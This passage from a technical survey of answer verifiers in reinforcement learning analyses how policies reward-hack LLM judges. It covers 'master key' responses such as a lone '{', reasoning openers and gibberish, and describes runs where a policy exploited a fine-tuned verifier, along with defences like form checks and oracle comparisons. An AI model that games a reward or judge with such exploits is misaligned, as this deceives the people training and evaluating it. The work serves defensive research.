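| xVerify, 3 billion | 99.3% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
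| General-Verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek-1.5B is a poor verifier on its own because it rejects almost a quarter of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to small models overthinking simple cases. When the rules run first, those cases never reach the model, and the model can only add to the answers already accepted. Even a weak model is therefore useful, as long as it doesn't accept many wrong answers.

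Combining rules with a verifier model can reduce precision. With DeepSeek-1.5B, precision on Skywork-OR1 fell from 98.8% to 95.4%, while recall rose only from 87.7% to 90.3%. With xVerify, precision stayed at 98.9% and recall reached 95.8%.

### A training run that improved

To test whether a few points of recall matter in training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question. One run used math-verify alone, and another used math-verify followed by DeepSeek-1.5B.

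| Benchmark | math-verify | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 55.0 | 57.3 |

The hybrid run took 25.7% longer, but the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because longer training did not close the gap. But each column reports the best checkpoint of a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

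Hybrids with General-Verifier also did better than rules alone on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the average rose from 58.7 to 60.6. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 41.4% to 45.0%. The gain was only seven questions, even though the rules had been rejecting more than half of the correct answers in that data. Recall matters, but a large loss of recall doesn't necessarily cause an equally large loss of accuracy.

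### Why this order lets empty responses through

The same reasoning gives the false positive rate:

F_hybrid = F_rule + (1 − F_rule) × F_model

Here F_model is the model's false positive rate on the wrong responses that the rules rejected. The hybrid's false positive rate is never lower than that of the rules alone. For a colon or a reasoning opener, F_rule is zero because the rules find no answer that equals the reference. F_hybrid then equals F_model, so the hybrid rewards these responses as often as the model alone would.

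DeepSeek-1.5B accepted empty answers far more often than ordinary wrong ones. On DeepScaleR, about 7% of the responses that math-verify rejected were correct, and the model judged these rejected responses with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50. Out of 1,000 rejected responses, it would therefore accept 35 of the 70 correct ones and about 15 of the 930 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 1.6%. In the adversarial tests by Huang and colleagues, it accepted 23.6% of empty symbols.

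In the earlier comparison, these rates and a recall of 0.968 on DeepScaleR mean that always writing the same symbol earns at least as much reward as honest work unless the honest policy solves more than (0.236 − 0.016) ÷ (0.968 − 0.016), or about 23%, of the questions. With rules alone, the symbol would earn nothing at any level of accuracy, so adding the model creates an incentive to write it. The successful run doesn't show that the hybrid was safe, and a policy did exploit a fine-tuned version of the same small model in the same position.

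A developer could instead require both the rules and the model to accept. Empty responses would then always fail, but so would every correct answer that the rules miss, and the model was added to accept those answers. A better solution is to run checks that can only reject before running the model. These checks lower the false positive rate for empty responses without requiring the rules to recognize every correct answer.

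### Requiring a well-formed answer

The simplest such check requires the policy to mark its final answer, usually with the LaTeX command `\boxed`. If a program finds no marked answer, as in a response that contains only "Thought process:", the response gets no reward and the verifier model doesn't run.

The penalty of −0.5 that Ma and colleagues give for a missing answer is useful on hard questions. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one bare opener. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't learn to avoid the opener. If the opener scores −0.5, GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong answer +0.58. This makes the opener less likely even though no response was right, but it also makes the three wrong answers more likely, which is a reason to use the penalty only for a missing answer.

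Extraction alone is not enough, because a policy can put anything in the box. In the run where a policy exploited a hybrid verifier, Huang and colleagues passed only the extracted answer to the verifier model, which still accepted a single "{". The program also has to check the form of the extracted text. It could require at least one letter or digit, and reject unmatched brackets and known openers.

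The reference answer allows a more specific check. If it is an option letter, the extracted text should name an option. If it is a number or formula, the text should contain a digit, a mathematical constant or a number word. This check has to be looser than the comparison that follows. A developer who requires every answer to parse as a formula will reject "forty-five degrees" before the model can recognize it. With a form check in place, the two rates become

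R = g × R_hybrid

D = d × F_model

where g is the share of correct responses that pass the form check, R_hybrid is the hybrid's recall on those responses, and d is the share of degenerate responses that pass. A developer can estimate g from a sample of correct responses, but a low d on a fixed list of test strings is only partly reassuring.

If the model receives only the extracted answer, a response cannot influence the verdict with a long explanation or a claim that somebody has checked the result, unless it puts that text inside the box. A length limit on the extracted answer leaves less room for such text, although long reference answers need a higher limit. A verifier trained on complete solutions may also judge isolated answers less well.

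### Leaving out the question

Another restriction is to withhold the question from the judge, which removed most of Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on mathematics. The table compares that judge with a smaller one that Zhao and colleagues tested in the same way. It shows each judge's average false positive rate over the ten master keys, first with the question and then without it. The last two columns show the rate for the most successful key when the judge doesn't see the question.

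| Dataset | 72B, average | 7B, average | 72B, worst key without question | 7B, worst key without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% | 62.4% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% | 6.8% | 22.2% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

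On NaturalReasoning, removing the question helped the larger judge only a little and the smaller one much more. The smaller judge is weakest on MATH, where it still accepts "Solution" as the answer to 22.2% of the problems and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to 16.8%, far above its average of 6.1%.

Zhao and colleagues report only false positive rates for this prompt, so its effect on recall is unknown. A judge that doesn't see the question may just output NO more often. A developer should also run the shorter prompt on correct responses, especially those the rules reject.

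Some answers can't be judged without the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) describes a torque problem with the reference "6.79Nm" and the response "6.79". The response is acceptable if the question asked for newton metres, since the unit is then understood. The paper also compares 1 + 3.14 with 1 + π. These are not equivalent if the question asks for an exact value, but an applied problem may call for the rounded one. In a multiple-choice question, a judge that receives only "B" and "pancreas" can't check whether option B was the pancreas.

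A verifier can judge many mathematical answers without seeing the question. Huang and colleagues withheld the question from their untrained judges to reduce overthinking, and one judge still converted 45° to radians and matched it with π/4. They gave the trained verifiers the question for context. The hybrid run that succeeded with DeepSeek-1.5B and the one that failed with its fine-tuned version therefore probably differed in their prompts as well as in the model's training. Running each model with the other's prompt would show how much the prompt and the training each contributed to the different results.

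Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics and being cautious about doing so in other subjects. A developer with mixed data could use two prompts, one with the question and one without, and choose between them by subject and answer type. Where only part of the question matters, such as the required unit, the degree of rounding or the list of options, a program could pass on just that part. This gives the judge less material for solving the problem itself, but no published test seems to have measured how well it works. Running the judge without the question and then, after a NO, running it again with the question would be a mistake, because the final false positive rate would be at least as high as that of the second prompt alone.

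### Step-by-step prompts and voting

A developer can also ask the judge to write out its comparison before giving a verdict, and take the majority verdict of several attempts. With five attempts per response, this method lowered the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B but more than tripled that of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on two Llama 3 judges. Each cell below gives the average false positive rate for a single direct verdict, then the rate with reasoning and voting.

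| Judge | All five datasets | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% → 69.4% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% → 41.5% | 79.1% → 77.9% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

Both overall averages fell, but neither judge became safe enough to use as a reward. Llama 3 8B improved far more on AIME than on GSM8K. This difference would follow from the self-solving explanation if a small judge solves grade-school problems much more often than competition problems.

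Voting helps only when a judge's errors are occasional. If each attempt accepts a response with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the majority of five accepts it with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If each attempt wrongly accepts a response with probability q = 0.3, a majority vote of five accepts it 16% of the time, so voting removes almost half of the false positives. At q = 0.7 the vote accepts it 84% of the time, so voting adds false positives. The attempts also share the same model and prompt, so they often make the same mistake. A developer who pays for five written comparisons may therefore get a less reliable verdict than one comparison would give on the responses a policy would exploit.

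More detailed instructions may work better than a general request to reason. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge for image questions a fixed procedure: identify the type of answer, extract the content of the box, and compare the two answers by a method suited to that type. On 273 difficult pairs of answers, the procedure reached 91.9% accuracy, against 79.1% for a plain question about equivalence and 67.0% for rigid rules. Consistency, meaning the same verdict in all or nearly all of five attempts, was 92.3%, against 78.6% for the plain question. Wang and colleagues also report that their policy exploited the plain judge during training.

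The extraction step gives the judge a definite point at which to detect a missing answer. But the 273 pairs consisted of rephrased answers and subtle errors, so the accuracy figure provides little evidence about how the judge handles empty responses. Extracting the answer with a program is safer when possible.

### Small models and bounded scores

TinyV, a 2025 method, uses a small model to find correct answers that the rules have wrongly rejected. The rules run before the model, as in the hybrid above, so the same formulas apply. Using a small model reduces computation, but the whole pipeline still has that model's false positive rate on empty responses.

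HERO uses the rules to bound the model's scores. Responses that the rules accept receive scores in a higher range than those that the rules reject, and the model's score determines only where each response falls within its range. For example, rejected responses might score between 0 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1. An opener that the rules rejected could then never score higher than an accepted answer, however high a score the model gave it.

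The bounds also limit the reward for correct answers that the rules miss. If the rules reject the correct answer "45°", the model can raise that answer's reward to at most 0.1. The protection is weaker when the rules reject every response in a group. If an opener earns 0.1 and three wrong answers earn 0, GRPO would treat the opener as if it were the only correct response, as it would with rewards based on the verifier's confidence. A developer who uses bounded scores with GRPO should therefore still reject empty responses before scoring, and could skip groups in which no response passes the rules.

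### Turning repeated errors into rules

In Zhao, Shi and Shi's AutoVerifier, each rule is a piece of code that can accept a response, reject it, or abstain. The first rule to accept or reject the response determines the result, and only responses on which every rule abstains go to the verifier model.

The system builds this code from the verifier's own mistakes:

1. Run the current verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and collect its errors.
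2. Group the errors by type of answer and type of mistake.
3. Have GPT-5.5 write a "rule card" for each recurring group, stating when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain.
4. Turn the card into code if the comparison is mechanical, or into guidance in the model's prompt if it needs judgment.
5. Test the code on examples it should decide, on similar examples where it could go wrong, and then on the whole collection. Reject it if it duplicates an existing rule or makes a new error.

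The card for the torque problem accepts "6.79" only when the question fixes the unit and the response ends in a single clear number. Another card corrects a rule that ignores capital letters and would therefore treat the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr as equal, although they differ in one gene. The new rule preserves capitals in such identifiers and rejects the mismatch.

After ten rounds, Zhao, Shi and Shi froze the code and the prompt and tested them on four benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-Mini as the model. Average accuracy was 91.03% with the benchmarks' own prompts, 91.29% with the new prompt, and 93.05% with the new prompt and the code, so most of the improvement came from the code. AutoVerifier beat the best earlier result on each benchmark by only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points, although the abstract describes it as better than existing verifiers "by a large margin".

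The code decided 2,665 of the 8,295 cases, which saved about a third of the calls to the model, and all of its verdicts agreed with the benchmark labels. By the earlier 3/n estimate, its error rate on similar cases is probably below about 0.1%. This accuracy seems to require careful testing, since a small set of generic rules that had not gone through the procedure decided 502 cases and introduced 15 errors.

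Among these decisions, the 989 rejections are the most useful for handling empty responses. Rules against invalid or conflicting outputs corrected 38 of the model's errors, and removing these rules lowered average accuracy by 0.43 points, more than removing any other group. One rule rejects a description of a process when the question asks for a short answer, and a verifier needs a similar rule to reject reasoning openers. However, Zhao, Shi and Shi did not test master keys or train a policy. Their procedure protects against errors that already appear in the 5,000 examples, so a developer would have to add degenerate responses to them.

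The remaining disagreements with the labels also show that this method can improve the verifier only so far. Zhao, Shi and Shi examined 80 of them by hand and found that 53 came from questionable labels or ambiguous cases and 27 were clear mistakes by the verifier. A developer who kept writing rules until every disagreement disappeared would often be fitting the verifier to errors in the labels.

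### Five responses through one pipeline

The following pipeline combines rules, input restrictions and a verifier model to grade answers to the question "Which acute angle has a tangent of 1?", whose reference answer is π/4. A program first extracts the boxed answer and checks its form. A missing or malformed answer earns −0.5. The rules then accept any answer they can match to the reference, and the model compares the remaining answers with the reference without receiving the question.

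| Response | Extracted answer | Form check | Rules | Model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a solution ending in a boxed π/4 | π/4 | pass | accept | not needed | 1 |
| a solution ending in a boxed 45° | 45° | pass | reject | YES | 1 |
| a solution ending in a boxed 60° | 60° | pass | reject | NO | 0 |
| "Thought process:" | none | – | – | – | −0.5 |
| a boxed "{" | { | fail | – | – | −0.5 |

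Only 45° and 60° reach the model, which has to accept 45° as equal to π/4 and reject 60°. Huang and colleagues observed a rule-based verifier miss the equivalence between 45° and π/4. The opener fails at extraction because it has no box. The bracket is extracted but fails the form check because it contains no letter or digit and is unmatched. Without that check, it would have reached the model, and the reward would have depended on whether that particular model accepts a bracket.

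A policy could still write "Solution" inside the box. A form check that only requires letters would accept it, leaving the model to reject it. For this question, the program can also require a number, a constant or a number word, because the reference is a formula. It can't do this when the reference is an ordinary word such as "pancreas", so the last stage needs a hardened verifier for those questions. Master-RM-7B is a candidate, but its training prompts included the question and the last step of the solution, so its low false positive rate may not hold for a prompt with only two short answers. The developer should therefore put every test string inside the box, run it through the complete pipeline, and measure how often each one earns a reward.

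## What happens when a policy is trained against the verifier

Running a list of test strings through a pipeline shows a developer how it treats those strings. But during training the policy writes the responses, and it learns to write more of whatever the pipeline wrongly accepts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on responses that no policy has optimised against it. Such figures overstate how well the verifier will work as a reward. To measure that, the developer has to train a policy with the verifier and compare the verifier's rewards with the verdicts of a more trusted judge.

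### Comparing the training reward with an oracle

The more trusted judge goes by the name of oracle. It scores responses but has no influence on training. The test has four steps:

1. Train the policy with the verifier's reward and save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
2. Have each checkpoint answer a sample of the training questions.
3. Score the same answers with the verifier and with the oracle.
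4. Plot the two average rewards next to accuracy on separate benchmarks and average response length.

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions per checkpoint and used GPT-4o, combined with the rules, as the oracle. GPT-4o received the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and had to compare the two answers step by step before giving a verdict.

If the verifier's reward and correctness rise together, the policy is learning to solve the problems, but if the reward rises while correctness falls, the policy is exploiting the verifier.

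A small gap between the two rewards is harder to interpret. A policy that answers a share p of the questions correctly earns pR + (1 − p)F on average, where R is the verifier's recall and F its false positive rate. A perfect oracle would give an average reward of p, so the gap is

pR + (1 − p)F − p = (1 − p)F − p(1 − R)

The first term on the right is the share of responses that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. If p is 0.5, R is 0.9 and F is 0.1, each term is 0.05 and the gap is zero, although the verifier is wrong about one response in ten. A developer should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

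Response length is easy to record, but it can either fall or rise. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one policy learned to submit both single symbols and long strings of random characters.

### A fine-tuned verifier that failed on three datasets

Huang and colleagues ran this test on hybrid verifiers, in which a verifier model judges only the answers that math-verify rejects. The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. At every step it wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, and GRPO updated it without a penalty for drifting from the original model. One run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 2,300 GPU hours.

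Combining rules with the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already worked better than rules alone, so they tried to improve the model by fine-tuning it. They took 1,000 questions from DeepScaleR, had a 32-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each, and had GPT-4o label the solutions. The small model then judged every solution eight times. They kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 20,000 that remained to produce R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, trains a model on the reasoning that led it to correct verdicts.

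Fine-tuning raised the verifier's average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that math-verify had rejected. But when Huang and colleagues used the fine-tuned verifier in training, its reward diverged from the oracle's on all three datasets they tried. The table compares the resulting policies with those from two other set-ups. The first two rows give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

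| Training data | Rewards separated after | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier | Rules and General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | about 450 steps | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | about 400 steps | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about 200 steps | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped at around step 450, but the oracle reward later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The score of 55.6 does not reflect the collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. A developer who looked only at best checkpoints would have rated this verifier slightly above the rule-based one.

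The damage is easier to see on the other two datasets. On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the best one trained with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the training reward exceeded the oracle's by about 0.2, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stagnated and then declined. The reported 35.9% amounts to one fewer correct answer, out of 198 questions, than before training. Rules recognize less than half of the correct answers in WebInstruct-Verified, so honest answers depended more on the verifier model and probably earned less reward. This may be why the policy started exploiting the verifier so much sooner on that dataset.

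### How a bracket passed for 0.3

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of gibberish. Huang and colleagues print the verifier's reasoning for one example of each.

In the first example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy submitted only "{". In its reasoning, the verifier interpreted this as a set whose only element is 0.3, a number it took from the reference. It then treated the set as equivalent to the number and accepted the answer. In the second example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy submitted random characters. The verifier copied them into its reasoning and marked the two answers as equivalent without comparing them.

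The static attack rates would not have predicted these exploits. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model accepted empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, but lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned model with these two attacks. The rate for empty symbols is an average over several symbols, so the fine-tuned model may have accepted "{" alone much more often.

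### Two verifiers without written reasoning

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR in the same hybrid setup, using the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the direct-verdict verifier that had resisted their attacks well.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
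| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 | 18.6% |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2% |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untrained small model and 15.3% for rules alone. The lead over the other hybrid is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, so the run is stronger evidence that xVerify did no harm than that it is better than the untrained model.

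The gap can be tiny even if the verifier made a fair number of errors, because wrong rejections offset wrong acceptances. In static tests, this hybrid had a recall of 97.7% on DeepScaleR. If recall was the same at step 550, the verifier wrongly rejected about 1.3% of all responses, and a gap of 0.0029 means it wrongly accepted about 1.6%. Both rates are still low, and the policy had evidently not found a way to raise the rate of wrong acceptances.

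Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer direct-verdict verifiers. In *Cooper*, a training run by Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) shows that leaving out the written reasoning is not enough. Their verifier, VerifyRM, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a replacement output layer. It takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and produces a single score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 58,700 responses to mathematics questions, keeping only those on which math-verify and the language model Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict.

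In static evaluation, VerifyRM scored 89.4% on the mathematics questions in *VerifyBench*, compared with 82.2% for the 3-billion-parameter xVerify and 84.4% for the best xVerify model in the comparison. Hong and colleagues then trained two small policies with GRPO on 10,000 questions, using VerifyRM's score directly as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with math-verify | Trained with VerifyRM |
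|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.9% | 57.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% |

Both policies ended up much worse than they started. At around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. A policy that solves about half of such problems can't earn a reward near 1.0 through correct answers alone, so the reward curve by itself should have raised suspicion. The collapse did not happen when Hong and colleagues kept updating VerifyRM during the run.

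The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. In the xVerify run, xVerify received only extracted answers that the rules had rejected, whereas VerifyRM alone scored every response. xVerify's annotators had marked responses without a settled answer as incorrect. VerifyRM was trained on cases where two other verifiers readily agreed, which probably included few degenerate responses. Its continuous score could also reward responses that a yes-or-no verdict would have rejected. Testing VerifyRM with the same rules and extraction step would show how much they contributed.

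### Weaknesses that the policy did not exploit

Not every weak verifier led to a failed run. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted about a fifth to a quarter of empty symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims of correctness, but its training reward stayed close to the oracle's. General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of the gibberish and 28.5% of the claims of correctness with an explanation. Still, when Huang and colleagues used it to train a policy on Skywork-OR1, the policy did better than the one trained with rules alone, and they report no reward hacking.

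They hypothesize that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the untrained model. More likely, the policy did not happen to write a working exploit often enough for training to reinforce it. Writing "{" takes no skill, and the same 7-billion-parameter policy did so against the fine-tuned version. The policies that exploited VerifyRM were also much smaller.

At 8,192 responses per step, the policy writes about 3.7 million responses in 450 steps. If one in a million is a lone bracket, the policy submits about four of them, and a verifier that accepts 24% of lone brackets rewards about one. Whether a policy discovers this exploit within a few hundred steps is then largely a matter of luck, so a single run without reward hacking is weak evidence that the verifier is safe.

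Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning makes rare exploits common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one camp that holds that hacking mostly reflects what the original model already did, and another that holds that training amplifies it. The argument for the first view is that, when training penalizes drift from the original model, the best possible policy keeps the original odds between responses with the same reward. If a model writes the right answer a thousand times as often as a bracket and both get a reward of 1, the ratio stays a thousand to one. This offers little reassurance on questions the model cannot solve, because it has no correct answers there to keep the bracket rare. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the runs by Huang and colleagues, which had no such penalty.

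The policy may also have had little to gain from the exploit. On the same training data, the policy in the xVerify run was earning 0.43 at step 50, far more than it would have earned from a symbol that works 24% of the time. But this can't fully explain why one verifier failed and the other didn't, because the fine-tuned model's average rate of 29.5% was also below what honest answers earned. The difference between the two verifiers' prompts may also have contributed.

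A stronger policy solves more problems, so it gains less from an exploit on each of them. But developers usually give stronger policies harder questions, where honest attempts fail more often and an exploit gains more. A stronger policy can also write a convincing argument that its answer is correct, and such arguments fooled several of the smaller judges more often than empty symbols did. Longer training also gives any policy more chances to come across a rare exploit. Huang and colleagues warn that an untrained verifier is not safe just because one policy failed to exploit it, and developers with larger policies should take that warning seriously.

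### How hardened verifiers fare in training

Very little of this evidence concerns hardened verifiers. Zhao and colleagues found a near-zero false positive rate for Master-RM, but they tested it only on fixed responses, so it is unclear what exploits a policy would find in a few million attempts.

The most direct comparison is in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH problems ten times with each judge. The runs averaged 42 false positives with a hardened judge and 655 with the same judge before hardening. This is good evidence that hardening can help during training, but it covers only a very small policy.

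Liu and colleagues report that policies trained with CompassVerifier improved faster and reached higher benchmark scores than policies trained with math-verify or other judges. But the DeepScaleR run with R1-Distill-Verifier also produced a checkpoint that outperformed training with rule-based verification before the run collapsed, so good benchmark scores don't rule out that a policy has begun to exploit its verifier.

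The xVerify run therefore remains the best published check of a fairly robust verifier against an oracle, though Chen and colleagues built xVerify for accuracy, not as a defence against a policy in training. It is a single run of 550 steps, only about 100 more than the fine-tuned verifier took to fail on the same data.

### When the oracle shares the weakness

GPT-4o, the oracle in these runs, also accepts master keys. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 28.9% of exam questions.

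An oracle with this weakness can still expose a bad verifier. Suppose a policy writes only one opener, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time and the oracle 50% of the time. The gap is 0.4, which is large enough to notice, though it should be 0.9 because none of the responses is correct. If the verifier also accepts the opener 50% of the time, the gap may vanish and the run will appear to have no problem. The test is therefore better at showing that a verifier fails than that it works.

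It is unclear how much this matters for the runs by Huang and colleagues. Their prompt differed from the one Zhao and colleagues used, and nobody seems to have measured how often GPT-4o accepts empty answers with Huang and colleagues' prompt. GPT-4o evidently rejected many of the brackets and random strings, since the oracle reward fell when the policy started to produce them.

Most of xVerify's training labels came from GPT-4o, so their agreement to within 0.004 partly reflects that training, and any error xVerify learned from GPT-4o would not show up in the gap. Training on GPT-4o's labels doesn't guarantee agreement, however, since R1-Distill-Verifier also learned from them and its rewards still diverged from the oracle's. The rising AIME score is more independent evidence that the xVerify run was healthy, because the evaluation script comes from Qwen's mathematics benchmark code, not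 from GPT-4o.

Using several judges instead of a single oracle reduces the risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of judges that grade open-ended answers against lists of criteria, uses the majority vote of a panel as its reference. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, while the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the final checkpoint.

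### What a convincing test would include

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task with an oracle that can't be wrong. Policies explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a second program can work out exactly which features determined each decision and score any explanation.

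Policies of about 4 billion parameters were trained with deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact program computed the true score of every response. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it could not detect irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this verifier scored the policies' responses to new cases at 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policies had learned to cite about eight features, including in one example where only three mattered. Their word counts were not unusual, so a developer monitoring length would have missed the problem.

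A policy can earn a high reward without exploiting the verifier. Another flawed verifier checked only the word "allow" or "block", which the policy already got right. The reward reached 1.0 almost at once, and the policy received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The policy's true score barely moved, ending at 0.714. Only the oracle reward distinguishes this harmless but useless run from the harmful one.

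This is a different task from checking answers, but the design is worth copying. Arunkumar and colleagues ran a control in which the exact score was the reward. It averaged 0.871 over two seeds (repetitions with different random numbers), which shows that the policy could have improved. They predicted the padding before training the policy, and they repeated the comparison with other models and software. Training against the flawed verifier gave worse results than the control in all ten repetitions, and the difference was larger than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the difference varied too much between set-ups to predict.

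A strict program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a single integer answer, which comes close to giving an answer verifier an exact oracle. A developer can include a few thousand such problems in the training data but still have the verifier model judge them. For other problems, the developer should use a panel of judges from different model families as the oracle, excluding any model that labelled the verifier's training data, and should first test the panel on empty responses. A simple program can also flag every accepted response that contains no number, formula, option or other possible answer, and a person can read a sample of them.

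The comparison needs an unhardened version of the same verifier, with the same prompt, policy and data. If the policy never exploits the unhardened version, the absence of exploits against the hardened one does not show that hardening helped. The runs should continue well past the step at which the unhardened version fails, and the developer should report results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one.

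Training runs need to be repeated because whether a policy finds an exploit depends on chance. After one run without a collapse, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a collapse is still 95%, and after ten such runs it is 26%. Ten runs like those of Huang and colleagues would take about 23,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why most of the results here come from single runs.

A developer can test the verifier sooner by putting the exploit into the policy instead of waiting for it to appear. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can amplify hacking behaviour that a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning. The developer can therefore fine-tune the policy until about 1% of its answers consist only of a bracket, an opening phrase or an unsupported claim of correctness. With eight responses per question, about 8% of groups will then contain at least one such answer.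 If the share of these answers falls during training, the verifier rewards them too little for them to persist. If it rises, the verifier has failed, and the developer may know after a few dozen steps.

This test covers only the exploits that the developer puts in, so it can't replace a long run in which the policy searches freely for exploits. That run should use a policy as large as the one the developer intends to train. The experiments described here used policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for much larger ones.

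## Finding and correcting verifier errors during training

A trial run can show that a verifier fails, but a longer run or a larger policy may still expose an exploit that the trial missed, so the developer has to keep looking for verifier errors during the main run. The number of errors is a poor guide to the damage they do, because random errors mostly weaken the learning signal, while a policy can learn to produce a kind of response that always triggers an error.

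### Two verifiers with the same error rate

Suppose two verifiers each accept every correct response and 5% of the wrong ones. The first accepts wrong responses at random. The second accepts a wrong response only if it ends in "{", as 5% of the policy's wrong responses do when training starts. On a question that the policy answers correctly 40% of the time, the average rewards are as follows.

| Response | Share of responses | Reward with random errors | Reward with pattern errors |
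|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| wrong, ends in "{" | 3% | 0.05 | 1 |
| wrong, other | 57% | 0.05 | 0 |

Both verifiers have a false positive rate of 5% and give an average reward of 0.43, but training can reveal differences between them. The next table shows where an idealised training process would end if it changed each response's probability based only on that response's average reward.

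| Question at the start | With random errors | With pattern errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% correct | 100% correct | 93% correct, 7% "{" |
| 1% correct | 100% correct | 17% correct, 83% "{" |

With pattern errors, a response ending in "{" gets the same reward as a correct answer, so both displace the other responses while the ratio between them stays the same. On the hard question, the policy starts and ends with about five of these responses for every correct answer. By the end, every wrong response ends in "{", so this verifier's false positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%, while the other verifier's rate is still 5%.

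### Does training tolerate errors or amplify them?

Some studies conclude that RLVR works well with an unreliable verifier, while others conclude that verifier errors can ruin a training run. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because the studies examined different kinds of errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the question or the response's other content. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

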